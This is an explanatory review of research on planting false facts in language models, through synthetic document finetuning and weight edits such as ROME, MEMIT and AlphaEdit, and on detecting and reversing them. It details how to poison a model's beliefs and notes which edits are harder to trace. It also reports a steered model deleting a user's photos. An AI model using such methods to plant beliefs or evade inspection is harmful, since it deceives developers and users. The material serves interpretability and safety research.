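# Whether language models can distinguish false facts planted in training documents from true knowledge

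## What it means for a model to tell planted facts from knowledge

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it can state about the world comes from the documents its developer trained it on. Some of those documents may be deliberately false. Researchers write fabricated documents to study how a model takes up new information, or to mislead it about its situation during a safety test. Attackers add false pages to a training set without the developer knowing, which is called data poisoning. In both cases the model ends up with a planted fact, which is a claim that someone put there deliberately. Planted facts are false unless the text says otherwise. Genuine knowledge is true information the model learned from ordinary training data. It is not obvious that the model, or a person inspecting it, can tell the two apart.

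In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on thousands of documents that assume cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. Asking whether such a model still "knows" that 450°F is wrong could mean at least four things.

One test is to challenge the model's claim that cakes bake at 450°F, either by objecting that recipe books disagree or by opening with the warning that Slocum and colleagues used, "You were just finetuned on something false", and see whether it goes back to 350°F. A second is to check whether the numbers the model computes while processing the claim resemble those for true sentences or those for false ones. A third is to ask the model whether the claim was part of its recent training. This tests recognition, which has little to do with truth, since a person may remember reading something in yesterday's paper and still believe it.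 A fourth is to ask what kind of source the claim came from, such as a cookery textbook, a forum or a batch of machine-written documents. This tests source attribution; psychologists call the human processes behind it source monitoring.

A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. A model could reject 450°F because it conflicts with the recipes it learned from earlier, without detecting any trace of the later training. It could also recognise the claim as recent and still assert it. Backing down under pressure is ambiguous too, because a model that gives way whenever a user objects would drop 350°F as quickly as 450°F. A model may also retain the old figure after learning the new one. In a transcript from Slocum and colleagues, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B mentions 350°F as common advice but settles on 450°F.

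### Weights and context

A model's weights are its billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Finetuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of text, such as conversations that turn a text predictor into an assistant, or forty thousand documents about hot ovens. The cake model was made by synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on many machine-generated documents, all written as if a chosen claim were true.

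Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. Training leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, and the model computes with W + BA. B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r is the rank of the correction. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, W holds about 67 million numbers and a rank-64 correction about one million. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64, but a much smaller change to the weights can be enough to plant a fact. A rank-1 correction, with about 16,000 numbers for a matrix of that size, also planted facts well once they trained for ten passes over the documents instead of one.

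A fact can also appear in the context, the text the model is given when it is used. Its source is then far easier to identify, because the model can still read the sentence that states it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) put false facts into the prompt of an unmodified model. The model sometimes answered in line with them, and when it did, it almost always named the prompt as its source. When a model has instead learned a claim in training, it can no longer read the documents, so anything it reports about them has to come from whatever traces they left in its weights.

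### Activations and linear probes

A model's weights stay fixed from one question to the next. Its activations, the numbers it computes from those weights as it processes a text, change with every word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model keeps a long vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from and writes to this vector, and the model uses the last layer's version to predict the next token.

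A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off such a vector. Given an activation vector h, it computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training chooses the direction w and the offset b from labelled examples. The language model itself does not change. For a truth probe the labels are "true" and "false"; Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 statements of each kind and read the vector at each statement's final token.

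Accuracy on the same 1,600 statements used to train the probe would tell us very little. If each vector has 8,192 entries, a linear classifier can almost always find a direction that splits 1,600 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test a probe on statements that were not in its training data, and preferably on entirely new subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues chose which layer to read by leaving out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and scoring the probe on the missing one. If a probe trained on geography can also separate true from false statements about chemistry, it has picked up something more general than place names, but that may still be something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. The same researchers warn that their probes might track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text.

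If a probe separates the cake claim from genuine knowledge, the person using it can tell them apart, but the model may not be able to, since information may be present in the activations without ever reaching an answer. For example, in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) took a direction in activation space that earlier work had associated with pain, added it to the activations of open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks, and then asked them what had changed. A linear probe distinguished injected pain from injected sadness on held-out tasks with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 98 to 100 per cent, but Qwen2.5-32B named the pain in none of 2,880 trials. The smaller models could be trained to report the injected state, and a LoRA trained on 80 tasks did so correctly on all 40 of the remaining ones. The injected state also affected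 behaviour. Under the pain direction, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than switch on a desk lamp in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under sadness.

The result for an injected pain direction may not carry over to planted facts. Models also differ in what they can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activation patterns that its model Claude can put into words, and a much larger set that it is less able to report. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was working on a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but kept writing fluent Spanish. Researchers therefore have to test, task by task, whether a model uses a given piece of information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024)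 requires such use before calling a representation belief-like, in addition to accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

### False, new, rare and fictional

Many features other than falsity can distinguish the cake claim from genuine knowledge, including how new a claim is, how rarely it appears, and whether it describes fiction. A report of last month's election is new but may be true. The birthplace of a minor medieval composer appears in very few documents but is still true. "Hogwarts is a school for wizards" is true in the novels, though not in the real Britain. To separate newness from falsity, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones in one of their probe experiments, so that a probe could not succeed merely by flagging everything that came from fabricated documents.

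Whether a model can tell real things from fictional ones needs a separate test. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether named things were real or fictional, and subtracted the average probability of "real" for 24 invented things (such as "orrenite", a made-up mineral) from the average for 24 real ones. A perfect score is 1, and the original Qwen3-8B scored 0.938. The average score fell to 0.620 across 25 copies, each finetuned on documents about a single false fact. The copies still classed real things as real, but the average probability of "real" they gave the invented ones rose from 0.008 to 0.343. For famous fictions that the model had seen in pretraining, the score fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. Apparently, SDF on one falsehood can make a model more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real in general, so such a shift need not be specific to the planted fact.

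How badly a planted fact clashes with what the model already knows also matters a good deal. Slocum and colleagues sort their facts into four categories by plausibility. The "cutoff" in these categories is the date the model's training data ends.

| Category | Example of a planted fact | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None in the training data |
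| Before-cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The sorting is a rule of thumb, but it isn't arbitrary. The probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training on the planted documents predicted how well the planting would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

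### What "belief" means

"Belief" here means a stable pattern of assertion, inference and action. A model believes that cakes bake at 450°F if it gives that figure under different wordings, reasons from it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and writes it into the code for a smart oven. Assertion alone is not enough. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. The models gave the false answer to a direct question 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time, but in a game whose choices drew on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models with matched truthful training. A model can also be inconsistent about a planted fact. One of Slocum and colleagues' models solved physics problems with the inverse cube law but identified the same law as false when asked to critique a text. Slocum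 and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how far a planted fact behaves like genuine knowledge. They measure it by generality (whether the model applies the fact in related tasks), robustness (whether the model maintains the fact under scrutiny and challenge) and internal representation.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a pattern counts as belief. On the interpretationist view, a system has beliefs if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the predictive part. They asked models for 16 different outputs about each case, from probability estimates to bets, and tried to predict some of the outputs from a single number inferred from the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of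 the time; for weaker models they did much worse. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) also favours attributing beliefs, at least to language agents, on almost all of the theories it surveys. However, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cautions that internal representations may not count as beliefs if they do not guide behaviour stably across prompts, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a state can represent the world without being a belief, because belief has truth as its standard of correctness. Models may also be role-playing, and according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a model finetuned with SDF may still be doing so. Both sides can accept the behavioural definition, since it requires only the pattern itself.

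### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose a researcher shows the model a list of claims and asks whether each one was planted. The hit rate is the share of planted facts to which the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine facts to which it answers yes. Reporting only the hit rate is close to worthless, because a model can raise it by answering yes to everything. Ferrara ran sham trials, with nothing injected, to catch this. He cites work by Hahami and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B seemed to detect tampering with its activations, but a general shift towards "yes" could explain the result.

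The usual remedy comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. The formula assumes that each claim produces some amount of evidence that it was planted, and that the model answers yes when this amount passes a threshold. If the amounts for planted and genuine facts form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Moving the threshold raises or lowers the rate of yes answers for both kinds of fact but does not change d′.

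The following numbers are invented. Each row reports 100 planted and 100 genuine facts.

| Invented case | "Yes" to planted facts | "Yes" to genuine facts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, neutral question | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Model A, after a warning about false training | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Model B, neutral question | 60 | 10 | 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53 |

After the warning, Model A correctly identifies 90 per cent of the planted facts, but it also labels 90 per cent of its true knowledge as planted. Reporting only the first figure would be accurate but misleading. The warning lowered Model A's threshold for calling a claim planted without improving its ability to tell planted claims from true ones. Model B identifies fewer planted facts, but it is the only one that distinguishes them from true knowledge at all.

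Yes-or-no answers can also hide a faint ability. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, describes a model whose report on whether its computation had changed never varied, so that its answers discriminated nothing, while the confidence it attached to them separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than an unaltered one; guessing gives 0.5.)

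A high d′ does not show whether the model is detecting that a claim was planted or only that it is false. If every planted claim on the list is false and every other claim is true, Model B could reach its d′ of 1.53 by spotting errors, without recognizing anything from its recent training. A test of recognition should therefore also include unplanted false claims and planted true ones.

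## Facts written directly into the weights, and how edits are detected

Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents to plant one claim, but weight editing can plant one from a single sentence by computing a direct change to selected weights. Because the change is small and the researcher knows exactly where it is, edited models are useful for studying whether a planted fact leaves detectable traces and what happens to the fact it replaced.

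The best-known methods, called "locate-and-edit", first find the layer where the model seems to retrieve a fact and then rewrite part of that layer. Researchers developed them on GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion), so those results are dated. Later experiments mostly use open models from 2024 with three to eight billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

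### Finding the layer and changing it

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which parts matter when GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They ran the model normally and saved its activations, then added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually makes the model answer wrongly. They kept the noise but restored one saved activation at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

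Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. The researchers inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's properties as the model finishes reading its name.

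Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats such a layer as a store of associations. The layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W. The vector that enters W is the key k, which encodes the subject. The vector that leaves it is the value v, which encodes what the model associates with that subject, so Wk ≈ v. With all the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the matching values as the columns of V, this becomes

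WK ≈ V.

To edit a fact, ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns exactly the value v\* for the key k\*, and among all such matrices it takes the one with the smallest squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² on the existing associations. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the layer now gives. C = KKᵀ summarises which directions the existing keys occupy, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that Ŵk\* equals v\*. The superscript ᵀ turns the column C⁻¹k\* into a row, and multiplying the column Λ by that row gives a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. Nobody has the full set of keys from pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

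To compute k\*, ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. v\* has to be found by optimisation, which searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the layer's output. A penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a" helps ensure that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit moves it to Paris.

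### A rank-one edit in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In each value, the first number stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. The store holds the Space Needle, with key (1, 0), and Pike Place Market, with key (1, 1). Both should return Seattle, (1, 0), and the matrix W = [1 0; 0 0] does this (the semicolon separates the rows). The edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, so k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1).

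1. The gap is v\* − Wk\* = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).
2. From the two keys, C = [2 1; 1 1] and C⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2], so C⁻¹k\* = (1, −1).
3. The denominator is (1, −1)·(1, 0) = 1, so Λ = (−1, 1).
4. The new matrix is Ŵ = [1 0; 0 0] + [−1 1; 1 −1] = [0 1; 1 −1].

Now Ŵ(1, 0) = (0, 1), so the Space Needle is in Paris, and Ŵ(1, 1) = (1, 0), so Pike Place Market is still in Seattle. Without C, the update would be [−1 0; 1 0], which would move the market to Paris too.

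The protection is limited even in this example. Suppose the Seattle Aquarium, which was not included in C, has the key (1, ½). The edit changes its value from (1, 0) to (½, ½), a tie between the two cities. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so ROME can only keep the total disturbance small.

Meng and colleagues tested their editing method on CounterFact, a dataset they built of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. They edited 7,500 of these into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they rephrased the prompt. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Finetuning one layer on the same statements reduced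 that figure to 40.4 per cent.

### Many facts at once, and associations to leave alone

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. It adds to the original matrix W₀ the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds, for each new fact, the difference between the desired value and the one W₀ gives. C₀ again summarises the old keys, but it is now multiplied by a number (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT only minimises its squared error together with the errors of the other associations. In the example above, with C₀ = [2 1; 1 1], MEMIT's formula makes half the change and leaves the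 Space Needle at (½, ½), because its old location is still among the associations to be preserved.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it finds the vector that the last of these layers should output. It then updates the layers from lowest to highest. Each layer supplies an equal share of the remaining gap between the current output and that vector, and MEMIT recomputes the activations before moving to the next layer. After 10,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset of real-world facts, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent after applying ROME 10,000 times in a row. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0 per cent before editing, 26.6 per cent after MEMIT and 0.9 per cent after ROME.

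Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect chosen associations by projection. Let K₀ hold the keys to preserve, and let P be a matrix that removes from any vector the part lying along those keys. Then PK₀ = 0, and whatever update Δ the editor computes,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀.

The layer's output for every preserved key stays the same. In the example, preserving Pike Place Market gives P = [½ −½; −½ ½], which sends its key, (1, 1), to zero. P sends the Space Needle's key to (½, −½), which is not zero, so the editor can still change the tower's location. A large enough set of preserved keys would span every direction and leave no room for an edit, so in practice the method has to treat directions those keys hardly use as if they were empty. Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with document training. AlphaEdit's edits are much harder to trace than ROME's.

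### Why the consequences may not follow

Suppose an edit makes Lyon the capital of France. For consistency, many other facts would have to change too. Paris would no longer be a capital, and a new ambassador to France would live in Lyon. Researchers call these changes ripple effects, and *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) is about them. To test for ripple effects, researchers ask the model about such consequences instead of repeating or rephrasing the edited sentence. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites this paper, among others, in noting that current editing methods do not carry an edit through to related facts.

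This is unsurprising given the algebra, because the edit is tied to the key for "France". A question about Paris produces a different key, and ROME computes its update to disturb other keys as little as possible. The method cannot identify which of them ought to change. Meng and colleagues needed separate edits even for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reversed sentence, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

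Some consequences of an edit do appear when the text names the subject. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text that described him working with the physician Joseph Lister and credited him with the first vaccine. An edit can therefore affect much more than one sentence and still leave the model giving contradictory answers. Questioning the model may reveal the contradiction, but that wouldn't prove the model was edited, because many unedited models contradict themselves too.

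### Detecting an edited fact

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, tried to determine whether a fact that an edited model returns in answer to a prompt comes from pretraining or from a later edit. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with facts from zsRE and CounterFact, using ROME, MEMIT and two meta-learning editors, MEND and MALMEN, which train a separate network to predict the change in the weights. They attempted 1,000 edits for each of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and editor, and kept those that also worked on a rephrased prompt. They gave the detector only rephrased prompts, because an inspector would not know the attacker's wording.

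The detector used AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision trees into one classifier. Its inputs for each fact were the last layer's activation vector at the prompt's last token and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The training set contained only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, and the test set contained different ones.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edits) and recall (the share of edits the detector flagged). Each range covers both models and both datasets. For the middle column, the researchers trained the detector on one model and tested it on edits in an instruction-tuned version of that model. For the last column, they also switched datasets between training and testing.

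| Editing method | Same model | Instruction-tuned version | Instruction-tuned version, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7–98.0 | 91.1–95.0 | 82.7–90.8 |
| MEMIT | 74.2–88.7 | 71.4–79.4 | 70.4–76.8 |
| MEND | 53.6–81.4 | not tested | not tested |
| MALMEN | 62.0–76.0 | 69.6–75.9 | 6.8–63.7 |

On a test set that is half edits, a detector that labels everything an edit gets an F1 of 66.7, so several of the MEND and MALMEN results are weaker than they look. Precision and recall also determine the false-alarm rate on such a set, so d′ can be calculated. For ROME edits of zsRE facts in GPT-J, the detector caught 97.4 per cent of the edits and wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of the other facts, a d′ of about 4.1. For MALMEN edits of CounterFact facts in the same model, it caught 62 per cent of the edits and wrongly flagged 38 per cent of the other facts, a d′ of about 0.6.

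When the researchers computed the same evidence from the unedited model, F1 fell to between 46 and 50, so the detector was not simply recognising the kind of fact that researchers tend to edit. ROME edits were easy to find in both CounterFact, where the edits are false, and zsRE, where they are real-world facts, so the detector was not detecting falsehood either. The main clue seems to be excessive confidence. Holmov and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL gave its answer an average probability of 0.045 for the original facts and 0.87 after ROME had replaced them. In the detection study, the activations for edited and unedited facts began to separate at the edited layer or soon after it, around layers 7 and 8 in GPT-J and layer 19 in GPT-2 XL.

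Detection weakens when confidence is a less reliable clue. MEND raised the model's confidence in unedited facts as well, and MALMEN raised it only slightly for edited ones. Detection is also harder when an edited fact and an unedited one have the same answer, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" (edited) and "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin" (unedited). When every edited fact in the test was paired with an unedited one in this way, F1 for MEMIT edits in GPT-J dropped from 88.7 to 71.3 on zsRE and from 77.9 to 72.8 on CounterFact. The researchers also assumed throughout that the inspector knows which editing method the attacker used, which a real inspector probably would not.

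A successful detector shows that an edit leaves a trace an outside classifier can detect, but not that the model itself uses that trace. The same limit applies to Ferrara's injected pain direction. The classifier learned from labelled examples, and nobody asked the edited models which of their answers were edits. To test whether a model uses the trace, researchers would have to change it, for instance by lowering the excess confidence while keeping the edited answer, and see whether the model's reports about the fact also change.

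### Reading an edit from the weights alone

A detector of this kind needs a list of suspect facts, which someone inspecting a downloaded model will rarely have. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to name the planted answer without a prompt, a list of candidates or the original weights. They fed the model five fixed, meaningless tokens and retrained the weights around the edited matrix until the model responded with the planted answer, such as "Glasgow". They trained on 600 edited matrices, each with its own planted answer, and tested on new ones. The retrained network is a decoding tool, so its success is weak evidence of what the edited model could report without that training.

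They also tried to undo edits. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

which one can sort by size, from the largest σ down. A ROME edit adds one more rank-one piece, usually a large one. In GPT-2 XL the largest piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical), so deleting that piece removed most of the edit. In Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20. There the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces, and the researchers had to delete more of them.

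| Method and model | Planted answer named from the weights | Original next token restored |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% |

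AlphaEdit is the exception in the middle column. Youssef and colleagues suggest that its projection makes edits less pronounced, so they no longer dominate the largest pieces. Restoring the original output required removing 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, compared with at most 15 for ROME. The last column is also somewhat optimistic, because it uses the number of deletions that worked best for each model, which an inspector without the original answers would have to guess.

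"Restored" means that the model returned to its earlier output, whether or not that output was true. After an edit had placed the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow, the repaired GPT-2 XL again gave Athens. The original Llama 3 gave Tim Tebow's team as the New York Mets, and the repaired model gave it as the New York Jets. Tebow played American football for the Jets and later spent several years in the Mets' minor-league baseball system, so neither output clearly shows what the model knew.

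### What survives of the original fact

If deleting a few weights from the edited matrix restores the original answer, Athens, the edit cannot have destroyed it. Holmov and colleagues tested this with a single mask for many edits. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros, one for each weight in the edited matrix, and a zero deletes that weight. They trained it on 3,000 CounterFact edits to make the original answer more probable than the planted one, while deleting few weights and keeping the model's other outputs close to those of the original model. They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits not used in training.

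Before masking, the edited models gave the original answer a higher probability than the planted one in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. With the mask, they did so for 68 to 82 per cent of the unseen edits, across ROME and MEMIT and GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5. The masked model's top prediction also matched the original model's in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, which is a stricter test because a third answer could be more probable than both the original and the planted one. The mask deleted between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the weights in one edited layer.

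The training and test facts came from the same ten relations, so the mask may encode something general about those relations. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because a fixed set of deletions in one layer cannot supply the right answers for 1,700 facts it wasn't trained on, which have about 200 different answers. Most of the information about those answers must have survived the edit.

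The researchers think an edit drowns out the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in later layers picked up this strong signal, while the later feed-forward layers contributed about as much as before. The mask removed the surge in attention and left those feed-forward contributions mostly intact. Llama-3.2 showed a similar pattern, although the surge came later, in layers 19 to 21. When the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, which suggests that most edits depend on the weights the mask removes.

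Holmov and colleagues think this also explains the missing ripple effects, since an edit that only suppresses one retrieval leaves the related facts unchanged. That is plausible, but they did not test the masked models on ripple-effect questions. The survival of the old fact also doesn't mean that the model detects a conflict. The edited GPT-2 XL answered "Glasgow" even though it still contained what it needed to answer "Athens".

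These findings cover edits that an algorithm writes into a few weight matrices. Holmov and colleagues did not examine AlphaEdit or the meta-learning editors, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* left finetuning to future work. Training on documents differs because it repeats a claim in many contexts and can also teach the claim's consequences.

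## Facts taught through fabricated documents

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) described synthetic document finetuning (SDF), and Slocum and colleagues built on it that October. Both groups had safety uses in mind. For example, a developer might teach a model false instructions for making a poison, so that anyone who gets past its refusals receives something useless. When Wang and colleagues taught models false information about four dangerous topics, the models almost always gave the false version after a successful jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals).

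### From one claim to forty thousand documents

The work starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. For the inverse cube law of gravity, the description has to include details that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether the Earth's year changes length under the new law or some mechanism preserves it. Otherwise, the documents could contradict one another. The person who writes the description therefore decides in advance many of the ripple effects that an edit leaves unresolved.

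The researchers reduce the universe context to a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists the kinds of document that might mention it, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific documents of each kind, drafts them, and criticises and rewrites each draft.

Wang and colleagues first reported that this last step, revising the drafts, made a drastic difference. They corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it, and revision had been fixing those contradictions. After they fixed the bug, revision still helped, but less. Slocum and colleagues also found one round of revision useful, but a second round left the results unchanged or slightly worse.

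Training uses the same objective as pretraining, with one small change. Slocum and colleagues put a short made-up tag in front of every fabricated document and leave it out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for the tag and 1 for everything after it, so the model isn't trained to predict the tag. The tag is still in context when the model predicts the document, so the model can learn to expect this kind of text after the tag and less of it elsewhere. The researchers also mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the finetuned model tended to mention the planted fact in reply to unrelated questions, which reflects the fact's salience more than the model's belief in it.

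Researchers usually train a model on 40,000 fabricated documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long (20 million tokens in total), plus 40,000 web pages. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a study of methods for comparing a model before and after finetuning, uses the same number and length of documents for false claims about cake baking and a Kansas vote on abortion. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models on one fact each, using 10,000 documents per fact.

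Some researchers who used SDF in 2026 to test how models behave dropped both the tag and the web pages, because their models could recite a planted fact on request and then ignore it during the test. The procedure also has side effects. Without intervention, the model that generates the documents reuses the same names and phrases, so one invented person can appear hundreds of thousands of times in a corpus. Chat models trained on plain documents also sometimes continue past the end of an answer into stray text.

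If fabricated documents teach facts less well than real ones, a weak result would reflect bad writing more than any resistance in the model. Wang and colleagues checked this with true events from after the model's cutoff. They collected real news articles and generated synthetic documents about the same events, then matched the two sets by number of tokens. The synthetic documents taught the events about as well as the real ones, and sometimes better.

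### How much training it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began giving answers consistent with the planted fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. The researchers tested no sizes in between, so the onset is known only to within that wide range. By 10,000 documents, the models mostly gave the planted answer to direct questions about subtle and before-cutoff facts. For egregious facts, additional documents continued to strengthen the effect.

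Repeating a small set of documents can apparently replace training on a more varied set when the model has little reason to doubt the claim, but it works less well when the model has more reason to doubt it. In another experiment, the researchers reduced the number of distinct documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw each document more often. Using a much smaller set did not weaken belief in the more plausible facts. For the implausible claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the researchers used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000.

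Wang and colleagues found that belief also rose when they made more passes over the documents and when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. When they planted egregious facts in three Claude models of increasing capability, overall belief stayed roughly constant. All three models date from 2024, so this is thin evidence about current systems. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that planting facts could get harder, since more capable models have stronger prior knowledge and may detect a conflict more easily.

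Training on fabricated documents can also teach a model a general tendency to act on facts stated in its prompt without naming the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a labelled part of the prompt. They then put a new false fact there and counted the answers that acted on it without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

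Adding more documents about the same facts had much less effect. In a separate run with 40 training facts, the rate on new facts rose from 8 per cent in the original model to 28 per cent with 100 documents per fact, and only to 32 per cent with 500. The model seems to have learned to write as though whatever appears in that position is true. A model that asserts a falsehood after this kind of training may therefore not have been trained on any document about that falsehood.

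### What the documents have to contain

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents in several ways to see which features mattered.

| Change | Effect on uptake |
|---|---|
| Closer agreement with the universe context | Substantially stronger |
| Clearer and more direct statement of the claim | Substantially stronger |
| More realistic documents | Much less important |
| Plain expository text instead of documents | Weaker |
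| Everyday language instead of technical language | Weaker on some tests |
| Conversations instead of documents, trained on both speakers | About as strong |
| Conversations, trained only on the assistant's replies | Weaker |

The first drafts of the documents in this experiment contained unfilled placeholders for names. Removing such obvious signs of machine writing mattered much less than removing contradictions. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents made no clear difference.

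When the training documents were conversations, models learned the false claim better if they were trained to predict the user's questions as well as the assistant's answers. This is a little surprising, since the model only has to give the answers, but the questions presumably take the false claim for granted too.

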